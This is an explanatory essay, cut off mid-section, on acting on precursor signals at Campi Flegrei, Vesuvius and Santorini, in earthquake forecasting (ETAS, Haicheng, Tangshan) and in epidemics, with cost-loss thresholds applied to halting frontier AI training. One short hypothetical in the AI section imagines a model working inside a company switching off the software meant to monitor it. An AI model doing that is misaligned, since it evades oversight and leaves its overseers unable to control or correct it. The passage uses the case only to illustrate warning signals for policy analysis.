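# Acting on precursor signals: what volcanic, seismic and epidemic warning systems teach about halting AI training

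## What precursor signals are and why acting on them is hard

A precursor signal is an observable change that sometimes comes before a harmful event and raises its probability. Examples include a run of small earthquakes under a volcano, or several patients in one city with the same unexplained pneumonia. Many governments pay scientists and doctors to watch for such changes because an early warning can protect people whom rescuers would reach too late. But often no disaster follows, and evacuating a town costs about as much whether or not one does.

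Campi Flegrei, west of Naples, is a caldera, a wide basin that formed when the ground sank into an emptied magma chamber. In the last full week of November 2026, instruments there recorded 102 earthquakes, the largest of magnitude 2.4, according to *Campi Flegrei Bollettino Settimanale* (2026), the weekly bulletin of the Osservatorio Vesuviano, which monitors the area. The ground had been rising by about 10 millimetres a month since February, and carbon dioxide emissions from the soil had increased at one site. The observatory's scientists saw nothing in these measurements to suggest a significant change in the short term.

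The shaking itself does harm. A magnitude 4.7 earthquake on 31 July, the strongest there in 40 years, injured 26 people (Xinhua, *Italy's civil protection says Naples-area quake injures 26*, 2026). By 5 October, 5,998 residents of Pozzuoli, the town in the middle of the caldera, were out of their homes under building-clearance orders (Cronaca Flegrea, *Bradisismo, crisi senza fine*, 2026). An evacuation for an eruption would be much larger, with about 500,000 people having to leave the red zone, according to the Civil Protection Department (2019), the Italian government's emergency agency. They would have 72 hours to leave by bus, ship and train under the plan described in Il Sole 24 Ore's *Campi Flegrei, with the escape plan the 76,000 inhabitants of Pozzuoli welcomed*. Leaving before an eruption is the only protection for people in that zone, according to the Civil Protection Department's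 online guide, *Phlegraean Fields*. The guide lists the alert level as yellow, the second of four colours.

Suppose the earthquakes grew stronger next week. Officials would have to choose between evacuating half a million people at once, perhaps for nothing, and waiting for clearer signs, which might leave too little time to move them. In the early 1980s, the authorities moved 40,000 people out of Pozzuoli during an earlier period of earthquakes and uplift, and no eruption came.

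Volcanologists call activity above a volcano's normal background unrest. In *Global volcanic unrest in the 21st century*, Phillipson, Sobradelo and Gottsmann (2013) reviewed the Smithsonian Institution's reports from January 2000 to July 2011 and found 134 volcanoes where they could measure how long the unrest lasted. Of these, 73 did not erupt and 61 did. The split was close to even at large calderas and at stratovolcanoes, which are steep cones, while seven of nine shield volcanoes, which are broad and gently sloping, erupted. The 'result depends on the sample, since 135 of the 198 volcanoes for which they could calculate the time since the last eruption did erupt. But observers are less likely to report unrest that comes to nothing, so the true share of quiet endings is probably higher than these counts show. Di Lorenzo, Sandri and Acocella (2015), in *Forecasting the fate of caldera unrest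 through statistical analysis of monitoring data*, state that most caldera unrest does not lead to an eruption. An official at Campi Flegrei, which is a caldera, can conclude that an eruption is a real possibility and that a quiet ending is at least as likely, which makes either decision uncomfortable.

### The vocabulary of warnings

A hazard is a process that can cause harm, such as an eruption of a certain size at a certain place. Risk also depends on who and what is exposed to the hazard, and how vulnerable they are. *Communicating the status of volcanic activity* (Potter, Jolly and colleagues, 2014) compares two places in New Zealand: the Auckland Volcanic Field, where 1.4 million people live, and the volcanic island of Macauley, where nobody does. An eruption that would be catastrophic in Auckland would do little harm on Macauley.

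The base rate is how often the event happens in a given period, ignoring all signals. A false alarm is a warning or protective measure that is not followed by a harmful event within the stated period, and a miss is a harmful event that no adequate warning preceded. The length of the stated period can determine whether a warning counts as a false alarm. At Rabaul, a volcano in Papua New Guinea, unrest between 1983 and 1985 cost the country an estimated 22 million US dollars, and the eruption came ten years later. Phillipson and colleagues list this episode among their false positives, but it would count as a success if the stated period were fifteen years instead of a few months.

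Two measures of false alarms sound similar but often give very different values. The invented figures below describe 100 episodes of volcanic unrest, ten of which end in an eruption.

| | Eruption follows | No eruption follows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorities warn | 9 | 18 (false alarms) | 27 |
| Authorities do not warn | 1 (miss) | 72 | 73 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The false-alarm ratio is the share of warnings that turn out to be false, here 18 out of 27, or 67 percent. The false-positive rate is the share of quiet episodes in which the authorities warned anyway, here the same 18 out of 90, or 20 percent. Residents who evacuate at every warning experience the false-alarm ratio, because about two in three of their evacuations turn out to be unnecessary. An engineer who wants to know how well a detector tells quiet episodes from dangerous ones will look at the false-positive rate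 and the share of eruptions that the detector catches.

The two differ because the false-alarm ratio depends on the base rate, which here is 10 in 100 if each episode counts as one period. The detector catches nine eruptions in ten and wrongly flags one quiet episode in five. If only one episode in 100 ended in an eruption, then over 1,000 episodes the same detector would catch nine of the ten eruptions and raise 198 false alarms, so 96 percent of its warnings would be false. If half of all episodes ended in an eruption, only 18 percent would be false. A high false-alarm ratio may therefore mean only that the event is rare.

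The warnings in the table are still useful. They raise the probability of an eruption from 10 percent to 33 percent, which is a probability gain (the factor by which a signal raises the chance of an event above its base rate) of about 3.3. But even if everybody reads the instruments perfectly, no eruption will follow about two-thirds of these warnings. A false alarm is therefore not enough to judge whether the decision to act was sound. This matters for Guadeloupe, the French Caribbean island where the authorities moved more than 70,000 people in 1976.

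### From the instrument to the all-clear

A seismometer protects people only if someone reads it. Potter and colleagues use the United Nations definition of an early warning system, which includes everything needed to produce a warning and spread it early enough for the people under threat to act on it. This involves six steps: detect a change, interpret it, decide what it calls for, tell people, act, and eventually end the alert.

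Activity at Kīlauea in Hawaii on 30 September 2026 illustrates the early steps. Earthquakes under the summit crater increased at about 2 pm, and some 40 followed over the next nine hours. At around 8 pm, tiltmeters, which measure the slope of the ground, began to record extremely rapid changes. Scientists at the US Geological Survey took this to mean that magma was forcing open a crack underground. At 11:01 pm they issued a notice, USGS (2026), warning that the magma might stop before it reached the surface or might break out through a new fissure in the summit caldera. They kept the alert level at "watch". Alert levels are a fixed series of published steps that show officials and the public how serious a situation is. The scientists were also in touch with the national park and the county's civil defence agency, which look after visitors and residents.

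Warning systems differ most in how they move from interpreting signals to deciding what to do. New Zealand separates the two roles. The research institute GNS Science sets the alert level and leaves evacuation advice to emergency managers. An alert system in Mexico, by contrast, includes evacuation advice. In Italy, the Civil Protection Department declares the alert level after consulting a national commission of experts, and the prime minister announces the later operational phases, "pre-alarm" and "alarm". When there are only minutes to respond, engineers sometimes design systems to act without waiting for a human decision. At Ruapehu, a New Zealand volcano with ski fields on its slopes, a system detects eruptions and automatically sends out warnings of lahars, which are fast flows of water and volcanic debris.

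Decision-makers need an action threshold, the probability of harm above which a given protective measure is justified. The threshold is low for closing a footpath and high for evacuating a city. This is why they use a staged response, a planned series of measures ranging from minor and reversible to highly disruptive, each tied to its own level of evidence. Communicating a warning is a separate skill, and it can become less effective if repeated false alarms have damaged the issuer's credibility.

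The last step is the stand-down, the decision to lower or end an alert and lift the measures attached to it. This decision is hard at some volcanoes, such as Cotopaxi in Ecuador, because they produce what Phillipson and colleagues call pulsatory unrest, in which bursts of activity lasting days alternate with days of no activity. During a quiet period, officials there cannot tell whether the unrest has ended or only paused.

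### What counts as a signal in each field

Volcanoes offer the richest set of precursor signals. Phillipson and colleagues sort them into earthquakes, ground movement, escaping gas, unusual heat, and changes in a crater lake, such as its temperature or acidity. What observers detect depends on which instruments they have installed. Of the 228 volcanoes in the full database, 121 had usable information on earthquakes and only 27 on ground movement. Volcanoes also lack a common baseline, because activity that counts as unrest at one is normal at another. Even a good signal can provide little information about timing. Biggs et al. analysed 20 years of satellite data from around the world and found a strong statistical link between ground deformation and eruption, but deformation alone does not necessarily mean that an eruption is imminent.

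Volcanic unrest can last from minutes to decades, according to PreventionWeb's *From rest to eruption*. At stratovolcanoes that erupted, Phillipson and colleagues found a median of 35 days of unrest beforehand, and about twice that at large calderas. At complex volcanoes, which have several vents or overlapping cones, the median was two days. That figure comes from only three volcanoes, but it is shorter than the 72 hours in the Campi Flegrei evacuation plan. If an evacuation takes longer than the unrest lasts, officials have to start it before they know much or accept that they may not finish.

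Seismologists have less evidence to work with. A swarm is a burst of earthquakes close together in place and time, and most swarms fade without a destructive shock. A foreshock is an earthquake that a larger one soon follows nearby. It looks like any other small earthquake when it happens, so nobody can identify it as a foreshock until the larger one strikes. Italian experts faced this problem before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which followed months of small tremors, and they were later prosecuted over what they had told the public beforehand.

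The typical signal of an epidemic is a cluster of unexplained illness, meaning that more patients than doctors would expect in one place and time have similar symptoms and test negative for the usual causes. In December 2019, doctors in Wuhan, China, noticed such a cluster of pneumonia cases, which were caused by the virus behind COVID-19. Many other clusters turn out to have a familiar or purely local cause. Epidemic signals differ from volcanic ones in two ways that affect the decision whether to act. The harm has already begun when the signal appears, because the patients are ill. Delay can also make an epidemic larger, because each patient may infect others, whereas it does not make an eruption more violent. Because infection crosses borders, the head of the World Health Organization can declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), a formal status under international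 rules.

### Frontier AI and what a training halt would stop

Some researchers and campaigners want governments to be able to stop the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, if it becomes too dangerous. A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, and training adjusts them. The developer's computers give the model text, images or practice problems, measure how far its output falls short, and change the numbers so that its next attempt is slightly better. For the largest models, this takes thousands of specialised chips and can run for months.

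Engineers call the processing power used to train AI models "compute" and count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic calculation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute used to train top models grew by a factor of 1.5 billion in fourteen years.

A training halt is an agreed or ordered stop to training frontier AI models, for a limited time or until set conditions are met. It would protect against future models more than current ones, because it would not by itself withdraw models that people already use. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a Compute Pause Button, which would temporarily halt training above a set amount of compute. Governments would enforce it through limits built into chips, a registry of chip ownership, and controls on chip exports and production.

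Any such scheme needs a trigger, a condition written in advance that sets off the measure once someone finds it has been met. Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer a compute threshold, and mention 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which regulatory proposals have used as an initial ceiling. They prefer compute because regulators can measure it early, before a dangerous ability appears, whereas tests for dangerous abilities cannot address failures nobody has thought of. They concede that compute is a proxy for risk. The threshold also goes out of date, because better methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute. Al Ramiah and colleagues would therefore have an expert panel revise it regularly, using broad tests of ability to help recalibrate it.

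A precursor signal for frontier AI would be a test result or an incident suggesting that a dangerous ability or behaviour is near. For example, a model might complete, in a controlled test and without help, most of the steps of an attack on a power grid. Or a model at work inside a company might switch off the software meant to monitor it. Neither event would itself be the catastrophe, and either might have an ordinary explanation, such as a badly designed test. Regulators who have only a compute figure know how big a training run is, which is closer to knowing that a volcano is large than to knowing that it has begun to shake.

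Nobody can yet fill in the four cells of the table for signals like these. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare advanced AI with aviation, where engineers can put numbers on the risk because they have a long record of flights and known kinds of failure. Advanced AI has no such record. A training halt also differs from an evacuation, which moves people out of the way of a process that nobody can stop, because a halt would stop the process itself and set back the companies and countries engaged in it. If one country halted alone, developers elsewhere could carry on.

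Can such signals ever justify an international halt to frontier AI training, and what would make acting on them legitimate, accountable and proportionate? A halt would be legitimate if those who must obey it had good reason to accept the authority of those who order it. It would be accountable if named people had to give their reasons and answer for the result, including when nothing happens. It would be proportionate if the burden it imposed matched the probability and severity of the harm.

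## Estimating what a signal means

Before officials can decide whether acting on a signal is justified, they need to know how likely the harmful event has become. To estimate this, they need to know how often the event happens anyway, how often the signal comes before it, and how often the signal appears when nothing follows. The last is usually the hardest to find, because people are more likely to remember a swarm of small earthquakes if a large one followed.

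### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, combines the three numbers. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 10 percent is the same as odds of 1 to 9. In this form the rule is:

odds after the signal = odds before the signal × (hit rate ÷ false-positive rate)

The hit rate is the share of events that the signal precedes. Statisticians call the fraction in brackets the likelihood ratio. If a signal is as common in quiet periods as before disasters, the ratio is 1, and even an alarming signal should not change anyone's estimate of the chance of a disaster.

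In the invented table of 100 volcanic episodes above, the authorities warned before 90 percent of the eruptions and in 20 percent of the quiet episodes, so a warning has a likelihood ratio of 4.5. Multiplying the prior odds of an eruption, 1 to 9, by 4.5 gives odds of 1 to 2. This is a probability of 33 percent, the same as counting the cells gives.

The result is very different when the event is rare. Suppose a destructive earthquake strikes a district in one week out of 10,000, and a burst of small earthquakes precedes half of the destructive ones but also occurs in 0.5 percent of all other weeks. The likelihood ratio is 50 ÷ 0.5, or 100. A burst therefore raises the odds of a destructive earthquake from 1 to 9,999 to 100 to 9,999, a probability of just under 1 percent. Counting gives the same answer. A million weeks would contain 100 destructive earthquakes, 50 of them after a burst, and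 about 5,000 bursts with no destructive earthquake after them.

This signal is strong, with a probability gain of about 99, but the earthquake is still very unlikely. A 50 percent probability would require a likelihood ratio of about 10,000. With the same hit rate, the burst could then appear in only one quiet week in 20,000, or about once in 380 years. Instrumental earthquake records go back about a century, so nobody could confirm such a low false alarm rate from one district's data.

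Odds are also convenient when there are several signals, because the likelihood ratios multiply. A second signal with a ratio of 10 would raise the probability in the example from 1 percent to about 9 percent. But this works only if the signals are independent, meaning that once we know whether an earthquake is coming, we learn nothing more about one signal from seeing the other. If a dry summer both lowers the water in a well and changes the electrical resistance of the soil, multiplying the two ratios counts the effect of the weather twice.

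### Forecasting earthquakes from other earthquakes

After the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, the Italian government asked ten scientists from nine countries what anyone could say about earthquakes in the short term. Their report, *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, Chen and colleagues, 2011), distinguishes predictions from forecasts. A prediction states that an earthquake of a certain size will, or will not, strike a given area in a given period, while a forecast gives the probability that one will. Operational earthquake forecasting means updating these probabilities continually and publishing them through official channels.

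These forecasts rely on the tendency of earthquakes to cluster. Larger earthquakes set off more aftershocks, and the rate of aftershocks falls roughly in inverse proportion to the time since the earthquake. In an active fault system, earthquakes also become about ten times rarer with each additional unit of magnitude, so about 10,000 earthquakes of magnitude 2 occur for every one of magnitude 6.

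The Epidemic Type Aftershock Sequence model, or ETAS, puts these regularities together. In its simplest form, which leaves out location, the expected rate of earthquakes at time t is:

λ(t) = μ + Σ<sub>i</sub> K e<sup>α(M<sub>i</sub> − M<sub>0</sub>)</sup> / (t − t<sub>i</sub> + c)<sup>p</sup>

Here μ is the background rate, and the sum runs over all earlier earthquakes. An earthquake of magnitude M<sub>i</sub> at time t<sub>i</sub> adds a term that is larger the more M<sub>i</sub> exceeds M<sub>0</sub>, the smallest magnitude in the catalogue, and that shrinks over time. Forecasters choose K, α, c and p to fit the region's past earthquakes. The model makes no physical distinction between foreshocks, mainshocks and aftershocks. During a swarm, forecasters recalculate the rate as new shocks arrive, and it jumps with each shock and falls on quiet days.

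A forecaster estimates the probability of a destructive earthquake by multiplying the expected number of earthquakes by the tiny share that are large enough to be destructive. According to Jordan and colleagues, the chance that an earthquake sets off a larger one is typically about 10 percent, but the larger earthquake that follows a magnitude 3 is usually only slightly larger. If the number of earthquakes falls tenfold with each unit of magnitude, the chance that a magnitude 3 sets off a magnitude 6 is about one in 10,000. A swarm of fifty magnitude 3 earthquakes would raise that chance to roughly half a percent.

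The gains can nevertheless be large. Since 2005 the US Geological Survey has used a simpler clustering model to update the chance of strong shaking in California every hour. Near the site of a magnitude 3 or 4 earthquake, this chance rises to between 10 and 100 times its long-term value. ETAS calculations for past sequences in California and Italy give similar gains. Models based on records of past foreshocks give gains of 100 to 1,000, but Jordan and colleagues call the gains they list "nominal" because they are very uncertain and mostly lack validation. Probabilities from competing models can differ tenfold for the same sequence. For the swarm before the L'Aquila earthquake, a retrospective calculation gave a gain of about 100 in the area of the tremors, but a one-day probability far below 1 percent. The probability of a destructive earthquake rarely exceeds 1 percent a day.

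Turning such a forecast into a yes-or-no alarm will therefore produce many false alarms if the threshold is low and many misses if it is high. Worldwide, only about 15 percent of mainshocks are preceded, within ten days and 75 kilometres, by a foreshock within one unit of their own magnitude. An alarm that depended on such foreshocks would miss most large earthquakes even if it never gave a false alarm.

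### Testing the forecasts

A model can fit past earthquakes very well simply because its designer adjusted it until it did. To guard against this, the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, an international partnership, tests models on earthquakes that happen after the models are submitted. Scientists may not change their models after submission or take part in scoring them. Some of these tests have confirmed gains of 10 to 100 for ETAS. Italian seismologists also issued daily ETAS forecasts from the morning after the L'Aquila earthquake, and these tracked the aftershocks well. Both results support the forecasts for aftershocks and moderate earthquakes much more than those for rare large ones, on which there is little data.

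Researchers can wait decades for a large earthquake, so they also test forecasting models on past ones. In a pseudo-prospective test, they give the model only the data that a forecaster would have had on each date. *Design and Implementation of a 25-Yr Pseudoprospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in China* (2025) does this with two versions of ETAS, refitting both for each forecast to all earthquakes from 1985 up to the day before. The period includes the magnitude 8.0 Wenchuan earthquake of 2008. One version uses a single background rate for the whole area, and the other lets the rate vary from place to place. The second attributes significantly more earthquakes to the background and fewer to triggering by earlier shocks. Two competent forecasters could therefore disagree about how much of the same swarm was triggered by earlier shocks.

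Reliable forecasts depend as much on the data as on the model. Zhong (2025), in *Earthquake Forecasting with ETAS.inlabru*, found that ETAS needs a record of at least one mainshock and its aftershocks to forecast reliably, and that its forecasts improve with more mainshocks. ETAS therefore can't forecast reliably for a district that has had no mainshock since its instruments were installed, although the residents there may be the people who most need a forecast.

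Newer methods have yet to displace ETAS. *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts* (2026) compares neural networks with ETAS and still uses it as the reference model. A version of ETAS with one extra parameter for the spread of the counts passes the paper's most important test, which concerns rare high counts. The paper also lists mistakes the researchers caught in their own work, any of which could make a forecasting method look better or worse than it is. One statistically significant result disappeared when they removed a single cell of the map. They had fitted their first ETAS baseline to a different catalogue, and the order in which they trained the models changed the scores.

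### Haicheng, Tangshan and the search for precursors

Many seismologists once hoped to do much better than this by finding a signal that would show a large earthquake was highly likely. China made the largest attempt. After earthquakes at Xingtai killed more than 8,000 people in 1966, Premier Zhou Enlai ordered a national prediction programme. *Revisiting the predictability of the Haicheng and Tangshan earthquakes* (Sornette, Mearns and Wheatley, 2020) reports that the programme involved 35,000 amateur groups at its peak, in schools, factories and public buildings. Amateurs and professionals measured such things as radon in well water, water levels and electric currents in the soil.

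In 1974 the National Earthquake Bureau concluded that a major earthquake would strike the area around Haicheng, in north-east China, within two years. *Earthquake prediction* (Johnson, 2012) describes what followed. A small earthquake in December prompted reports of geese flying into trees and pigs biting each other. An earthquake swarm began in early February 1975, and by 2 pm on 4 February officials were evacuating the city in earnest. The magnitude 7.3 earthquake struck at 7:36 that evening. It killed 2,041 people, in a place where 100,000 casualties might have been normal, according to an early USGS account. A year later the US National Research Council concluded that earthquake prediction might be possible within ten years in areas with good instruments.

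The Chinese records stayed closed for almost three decades. When Kelin Wang of the Geological Survey of Canada and his colleagues gained access to them, they found that individual scientists had predicted the earthquake in the final days, but nobody had issued an official short-term prediction. The foreshocks alone prompted the final decisions to warn and evacuate. The geology blog post *A genuine quake prediction, or inspired guesswork?* (Highly Allochthonous, 2006) quotes their verdict that the prediction was "a blend of confusion, empirical analysis, intuitive judgment, and good luck". The evacuation saved many lives, but it depended on a strong run of foreshocks, which most large earthquakes lack.

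Tangshan, 450 kilometres away, had no such foreshocks. An earthquake destroyed the city on 28 July 1976 and killed about 242,000 people. The same programme was watching the region and issued no official warning. Taipei Times (2006) reports that some experts had predicted an earthquake and that officials may have withheld their warnings. On 14 July, a seismologist named Huang predicted in writing that an earthquake of magnitude 5 or above would occur between 15 July and 5 August. The failure to issue a warning may have been a tragic oversight, but with so many people looking for signs, some predictions would come true by luck. To judge Huang's, one would need to know how many similar predictions had reached the authorities that year and failed.

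Sornette and colleagues argue that the data did contain a warning. They counted anomalies of all types from a list that a Chinese scientist had published in 1981. In the two years before the Tangshan earthquake, the yearly count rose from 25 to 102, and before Haicheng it rose from 10 to 38. When they analysed the Tangshan data as if in real time, they found that the acceleration might have given a few days' notice. The signals were much more confusing at the time. Gravity and magnetic anomalies appeared farther from Tangshan as the earthquake approached, some late radon anomalies were more than 400 kilometres away, and the changes in soil stress clustered more around Beijing.

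The false-positive rate is missing. The 1981 list appears to include only stations that recorded an anomaly. A separate official map shows 41 electric-current stations, of which 26 (63 percent) recorded an anomaly. If a similar share would have reported one in a year without an earthquake, the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the anomalies are worthless as a warning. An unusually dry period before the earthquake could also have lowered the water in the wells and raised the radon levels. Sornette and colleagues think there is an earthquake signal in addition to such weather effects, but they acknowledge that two earthquakes are too few to establish how often anomalies cluster in ordinary times.

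Reviews of research on earthquake precursors have been discouraging. By 1994 an international panel of seismologists had examined 40 proposed precursors. It rejected 31, left four undecided and placed five on a preliminary list of significant precursors, two of which rested on a single observation each. In 2011 Jordan and colleagues reviewed work on ground strain, radon, groundwater, electromagnetic signals, animal behaviour and patterns of small earthquakes, and concluded that nobody had found a precursor that reliably signals a large earthquake. Much of the research, they wrote, allowed such wide ranges of distance, time and magnitude that some match was inevitable. Few studies had enough data from quiet periods to count false alarms. The best-tested methods, which look for patterns in small earthquakes, achieved gains of only two to four, and 30 to 70 percent of their alarms were false.

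Equipment failures also produced false signals. John Filson, who ran earthquake studies at the US Geological Survey, told Johnson that researchers would phone to demand that he act on a big signal. When he called back a few days later, the cause was often a burnt-out component. At Parkfield, California, where similar earthquakes had recurred about every 22 years, the Survey forecast with 95 percent confidence that the next one would come before 1993, and installed instruments around the fault. The earthquake came in 2004, with no obvious precursor.

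### Combining weak signals at volcanoes

Volcanologists have more kinds of signal to work with than seismologists, but each kind can have causes other than a coming eruption, so the hard part is combining them.

One method is the event tree, which breaks a crisis into a chain of questions. Is magma causing the unrest? If so, will it reach the surface? If it does, will the eruption be explosive? Scientists estimate a probability for each branch, given the earlier answers, and multiply the probabilities along a path. With invented probabilities of 60, 30 and 40 percent for the three yes answers, the chance of an explosive eruption is about 7 percent. Splitting the problem lets people use different evidence for each question and shows where they disagree.

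When there are too few past eruptions to base estimates on, scientists use structured expert elicitation, a formal procedure for collecting and combining judgements. In the version devised by the mathematician Roger Cooke, experts first answer test questions whose answers only the organiser knows. For each question, they give a best estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90 percent of the time. The organiser then averages the group's answers to the real questions, giving more weight to experts whose test ranges were narrow and contained the true value about 90 percent of the time. Seniority and confidence do not affect the weights. However, skill on the test questions may not carry over to an eruption unlike any the experts have seen.

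A Bayesian belief network applies Bayes' rule to many signs at once. It is a diagram in which arrows lead from a hidden cause, such as the state of the volcano, to observable signs. For each sign, scientists fill in a table of how likely it is under each possible state. Software then calculates the probability of each state from the signs observed. The absence of a sign also counts as evidence, and if an instrument fails, the calculation can continue without its data.

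In January 2011, earthquakes increased sharply beneath the Greek island of Santorini, a volcanic caldera popular with tourists, and the ground began to rise. A year later, the British government wanted to know how much danger its citizens there faced. Two scientists advising it built a network with four possible outcomes for 2012: no magmatic activity, a failed intrusion (magma rises but does not erupt), an eruption starting with a lava flow or dome, and an eruption starting with an explosion.

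The scientists began with the base rate. Past eruptions had come about 70 years apart on average, and they put the chance of magmatic activity in any one year at about 2 percent. A different statistical method that accounted for the 62 years since the last eruption gave an eruption probability of only 0.6 percent. They used the higher figure to be cautious. They assumed that a lava eruption was three times as likely as a failed intrusion, and a failed intrusion five times as likely as an explosion, which gives annual chances of roughly 1.4, 0.5 and 0.1 percent respectively.

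The basic network had four signs: earthquakes from breaking rock, tremors of the kind moving fluid causes, uplift, and magmatic gas. With all four present, the probability of a lava eruption within twelve months rose from about 1.4 percent to 77 percent. A failed intrusion was twice as likely as an explosion. The odds of a lava eruption increased more than 200-fold, as they would if each sign had multiplied them by about four. Four fairly weak signs can therefore be strong evidence together. The scientists concluded that people cannot reliably combine even three or four indicators in their heads.

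The 77 percent is the network's output for a full set of signs, not an official forecast. One of the two scientists had chosen the input values in a few hours. Nobody knew how often unrest ends in a failed intrusion, so the value for that was a guess. The scientists also warned that stresses in the wider crust, unrelated to magma, might explain both the earthquakes and the uplift. The basic network grouped that possibility with ordinary quiet years, so it could have treated the earthquakes and uplift as separate pieces of evidence even if they had the same cause. The unrest died down and no eruption followed. If it had worsened, the scientists would have asked more experts to revise the values, but they thought it much better to build such a network before a crisis. One of the two, with other colleagues, also applied the method in hindsight to the 1976 crisis in Guadeloupe.

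### Checking an estimate

Santorini's quiet ending doesn't show whether the network estimated the risk well, because one outcome is compatible with almost any probability. Checking that takes a long series of estimates, which Jordan and colleagues judge on reliability and skill. Reliability, or calibration, means that events happen as often as the forecasts imply, so an earthquake should occur on about one in a hundred of the days with a 1 percent forecast. Skill means doing better than a simple reference, such as the long-term average. A forecast that an earthquake above magnitude 4 will strike somewhere in Italy next year is very reliable but has no skill, because one strikes almost every year.

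Forecasts of rare events can only be checked over a very long series. Suppose a seismologist forecasts a 0.5 percent chance of an earthquake on each of 200 days, and none occurs. If the forecasts were right, the chance of seeing no earthquake was 37 percent. If the true probability was ten times lower, that chance was 90 percent. Two hundred days are therefore too few to distinguish a good forecast from one that is ten times too high. Forecasters address this by pooling data from many regions or by testing their models on smaller earthquakes, which are more common. The second approach assumes that large earthquakes follow the same pattern as small ones, becoming about ten times rarer with each step up in magnitude. That pattern must fail at some magnitude because faults are finite.

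Pooling records helps only if they include episodes in which the feared event never happened. Volcano observers are least likely to report these episodes, and omitting them makes the estimated false-positive rate too low, so every later signal looks more dangerous than it is. An observatory can avoid this by recording its estimated probability of an eruption at the start of every episode and keeping the entry even if the unrest fades. If it has kept all its past alerts, it can also use them for a rougher check of the false-positive rate.

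## Choosing the probability at which to act

Suppose volcanologists estimate an 8 percent chance of a dangerous eruption in the next month, and everyone trusts the estimate. Officials still have to decide whether 8 percent is high enough to evacuate a town. One way to decide is to compare the losses an evacuation would cause with the losses it would prevent.

### The cost-loss rule

Let C be the cost of a protective measure and L the loss it would avert if the event happened. If officials take the measure, they pay C whatever the volcano does. If they do not, they lose L with probability P, which is an expected loss of P × L. Taking the measure is cheaper on average if C is smaller than P × L, or in other words if

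P > C ÷ L

This is the cost-loss rule, and C ÷ L is the action threshold. L includes only losses that the measure would prevent. An evacuation cannot save houses from lava, so officials should exclude their value. P must cover the same period as the measure, because a one-month evacuation protects nobody from an eruption in the sixth week.

Suppose an evacuation causes a loss of 1 unit and would avert a loss of 20 if the volcano erupted. The threshold for evacuating is then a 5 percent probability of eruption (1 ÷ 20). If officials faced that probability on 100 occasions, they would lose 100 units by always evacuating. They would also lose about 100 by never evacuating, since they could expect about five eruptions at 20 units each. If the probability were 8 percent, they would still lose 100 units by always evacuating, but about 160 by never evacuating.

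If officials ordered 100 evacuations, each at a 5 percent probability of eruption, about 95 would be false alarms. They could reduce false alarms to half of all evacuations by waiting until the probability reached 50 percent. But if they don't order an evacuation at 40 percent, they accept an expected loss of 8 units to avoid a loss of 1.

Cheaper measures often have lower thresholds. Suppose moving hospital patients out early costs 0.02 units and averts a loss of 2, because patients are slow to move and likely to die if an eruption catches them. The threshold is 1 percent, so officials should move the patients long before they evacuate the town. Evacuating everyone else then costs 0.98 units and averts a loss of 18, which gives a threshold of 5.4 percent. A cheap measure can still have a high threshold if it averts little. If it cost 0.02 units but averted a loss of only 0.1, its threshold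 would be 20 percent. *Principles of volcanic risk metrics* (Marzocchi and Woo, 2009) suggests that measures worth taking at low probabilities include putting emergency services on high alert, commandeering extra transport and shutting down some safety-critical systems.

### Putting numbers on Vesuvius, Campi Flegrei and Auckland

To use the rule for a real city, someone has to estimate C and L. Woo (2008), in *Probabilistic criteria for volcano evacuation decisions*, made this easier by writing the threshold in terms of the individual evacuee:

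threshold = (R ÷ V) ÷ E

R is the average cost of the evacuation per person, V is the amount society will pay to save one life, and E is the share of evacuees whom the evacuation would save if the volcano erupted. The number of evacuees cancels out because the total cost and the number of lives saved both rise in proportion to it.

For Vesuvius, Marzocchi and Woo took R to be €8,000 for three months away from home, about a quarter of Italy's yearly output per person. They based V on VesuVia, a scheme in which the authorities offered families €30,000 to move out of the red zone, or about €8,600 a person. Someone who stayed for another 40 years had roughly a 1 percent chance of dying in an eruption, so the offer implied a value of about €860,000 per life saved, which they rounded down to €800,000.

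The main danger at Vesuvius is a pyroclastic flow, a fast avalanche of hot gas and ash. Simulations suggested that one would cover 10 to 20 percent of the surrounding area. Allowing for people who would not leave in time, Marzocchi and Woo set E at 10 percent. The threshold is then 0.01 ÷ 0.1, or 10 percent. At that threshold, a resident has a 1 percent chance of dying (a 10 percent chance of an eruption times a 10 percent chance of dying in it), and the authorities would spend €8,000 to remove that risk.

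The result depends heavily on the inputs. If VesuVia had offered families twice as much, V would have doubled and the threshold would have fallen to 5 percent. Marzocchi and Woo present their figures as illustrative and expect that civil protection authorities may need to revise many of them substantially.

Nobody knows where in the Campi Flegrei caldera the next vent will open, so Marzocchi and Woo divided the area into one-kilometre squares and used an event tree to estimate the monthly chance of a pyroclastic flow reaching each square. They assumed a flow would kill everyone in any square it reached, which makes E about 1 and the threshold 1 percent. In their example, instruments detect unrest near Monte Nuovo, a cone inside the caldera, and officials evacuate only the squares where the probability is above 1 percent.

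The same arithmetic can rule out an evacuation. Vesuvius has an outer yellow zone that only a very large eruption would threaten, and Marzocchi and Woo assumed that about one eruption in ten would be that large. Even if scientists were certain of an eruption, the chance of a very large one would be only about 10 percent. If fewer than 10 percent of the zone's residents would owe their lives to an evacuation, the threshold for ordering one would be above 10 percent, and the probability could never reach it. Marzocchi and Woo thought this likely and concluded that the plan could stay limited to the red zone. Their conclusion depends on the assumption that monitoring cannot reveal an eruption's size in advance. Some volcanologists disagreed with the limit and wanted the plan to cover an eruption like the one that destroyed Pompeii.

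*Cost-benefit analysis for evacuation decision-support* gives evacuation thresholds for the Auckland Volcanic Field, using two values for a life and two lengths of evacuation. These thresholds are probabilities of volcanic impact, so they are more comparable to the 1 percent per square at Campi Flegrei than to the 10 percent for an eruption of Vesuvius.

| Value placed on a life | One-month evacuation | Three-month evacuation |
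|---|---|---|
| NZ$4.46 million | 0.3 percent | 0.8 percent |
| NZ$1.8 million | 0.7 percent | 2.0 percent |

The highest threshold is more than seven times the lowest, although the volcanic evidence is the same in all four cases.

### Would evacuating L'Aquila have been worthwhile?

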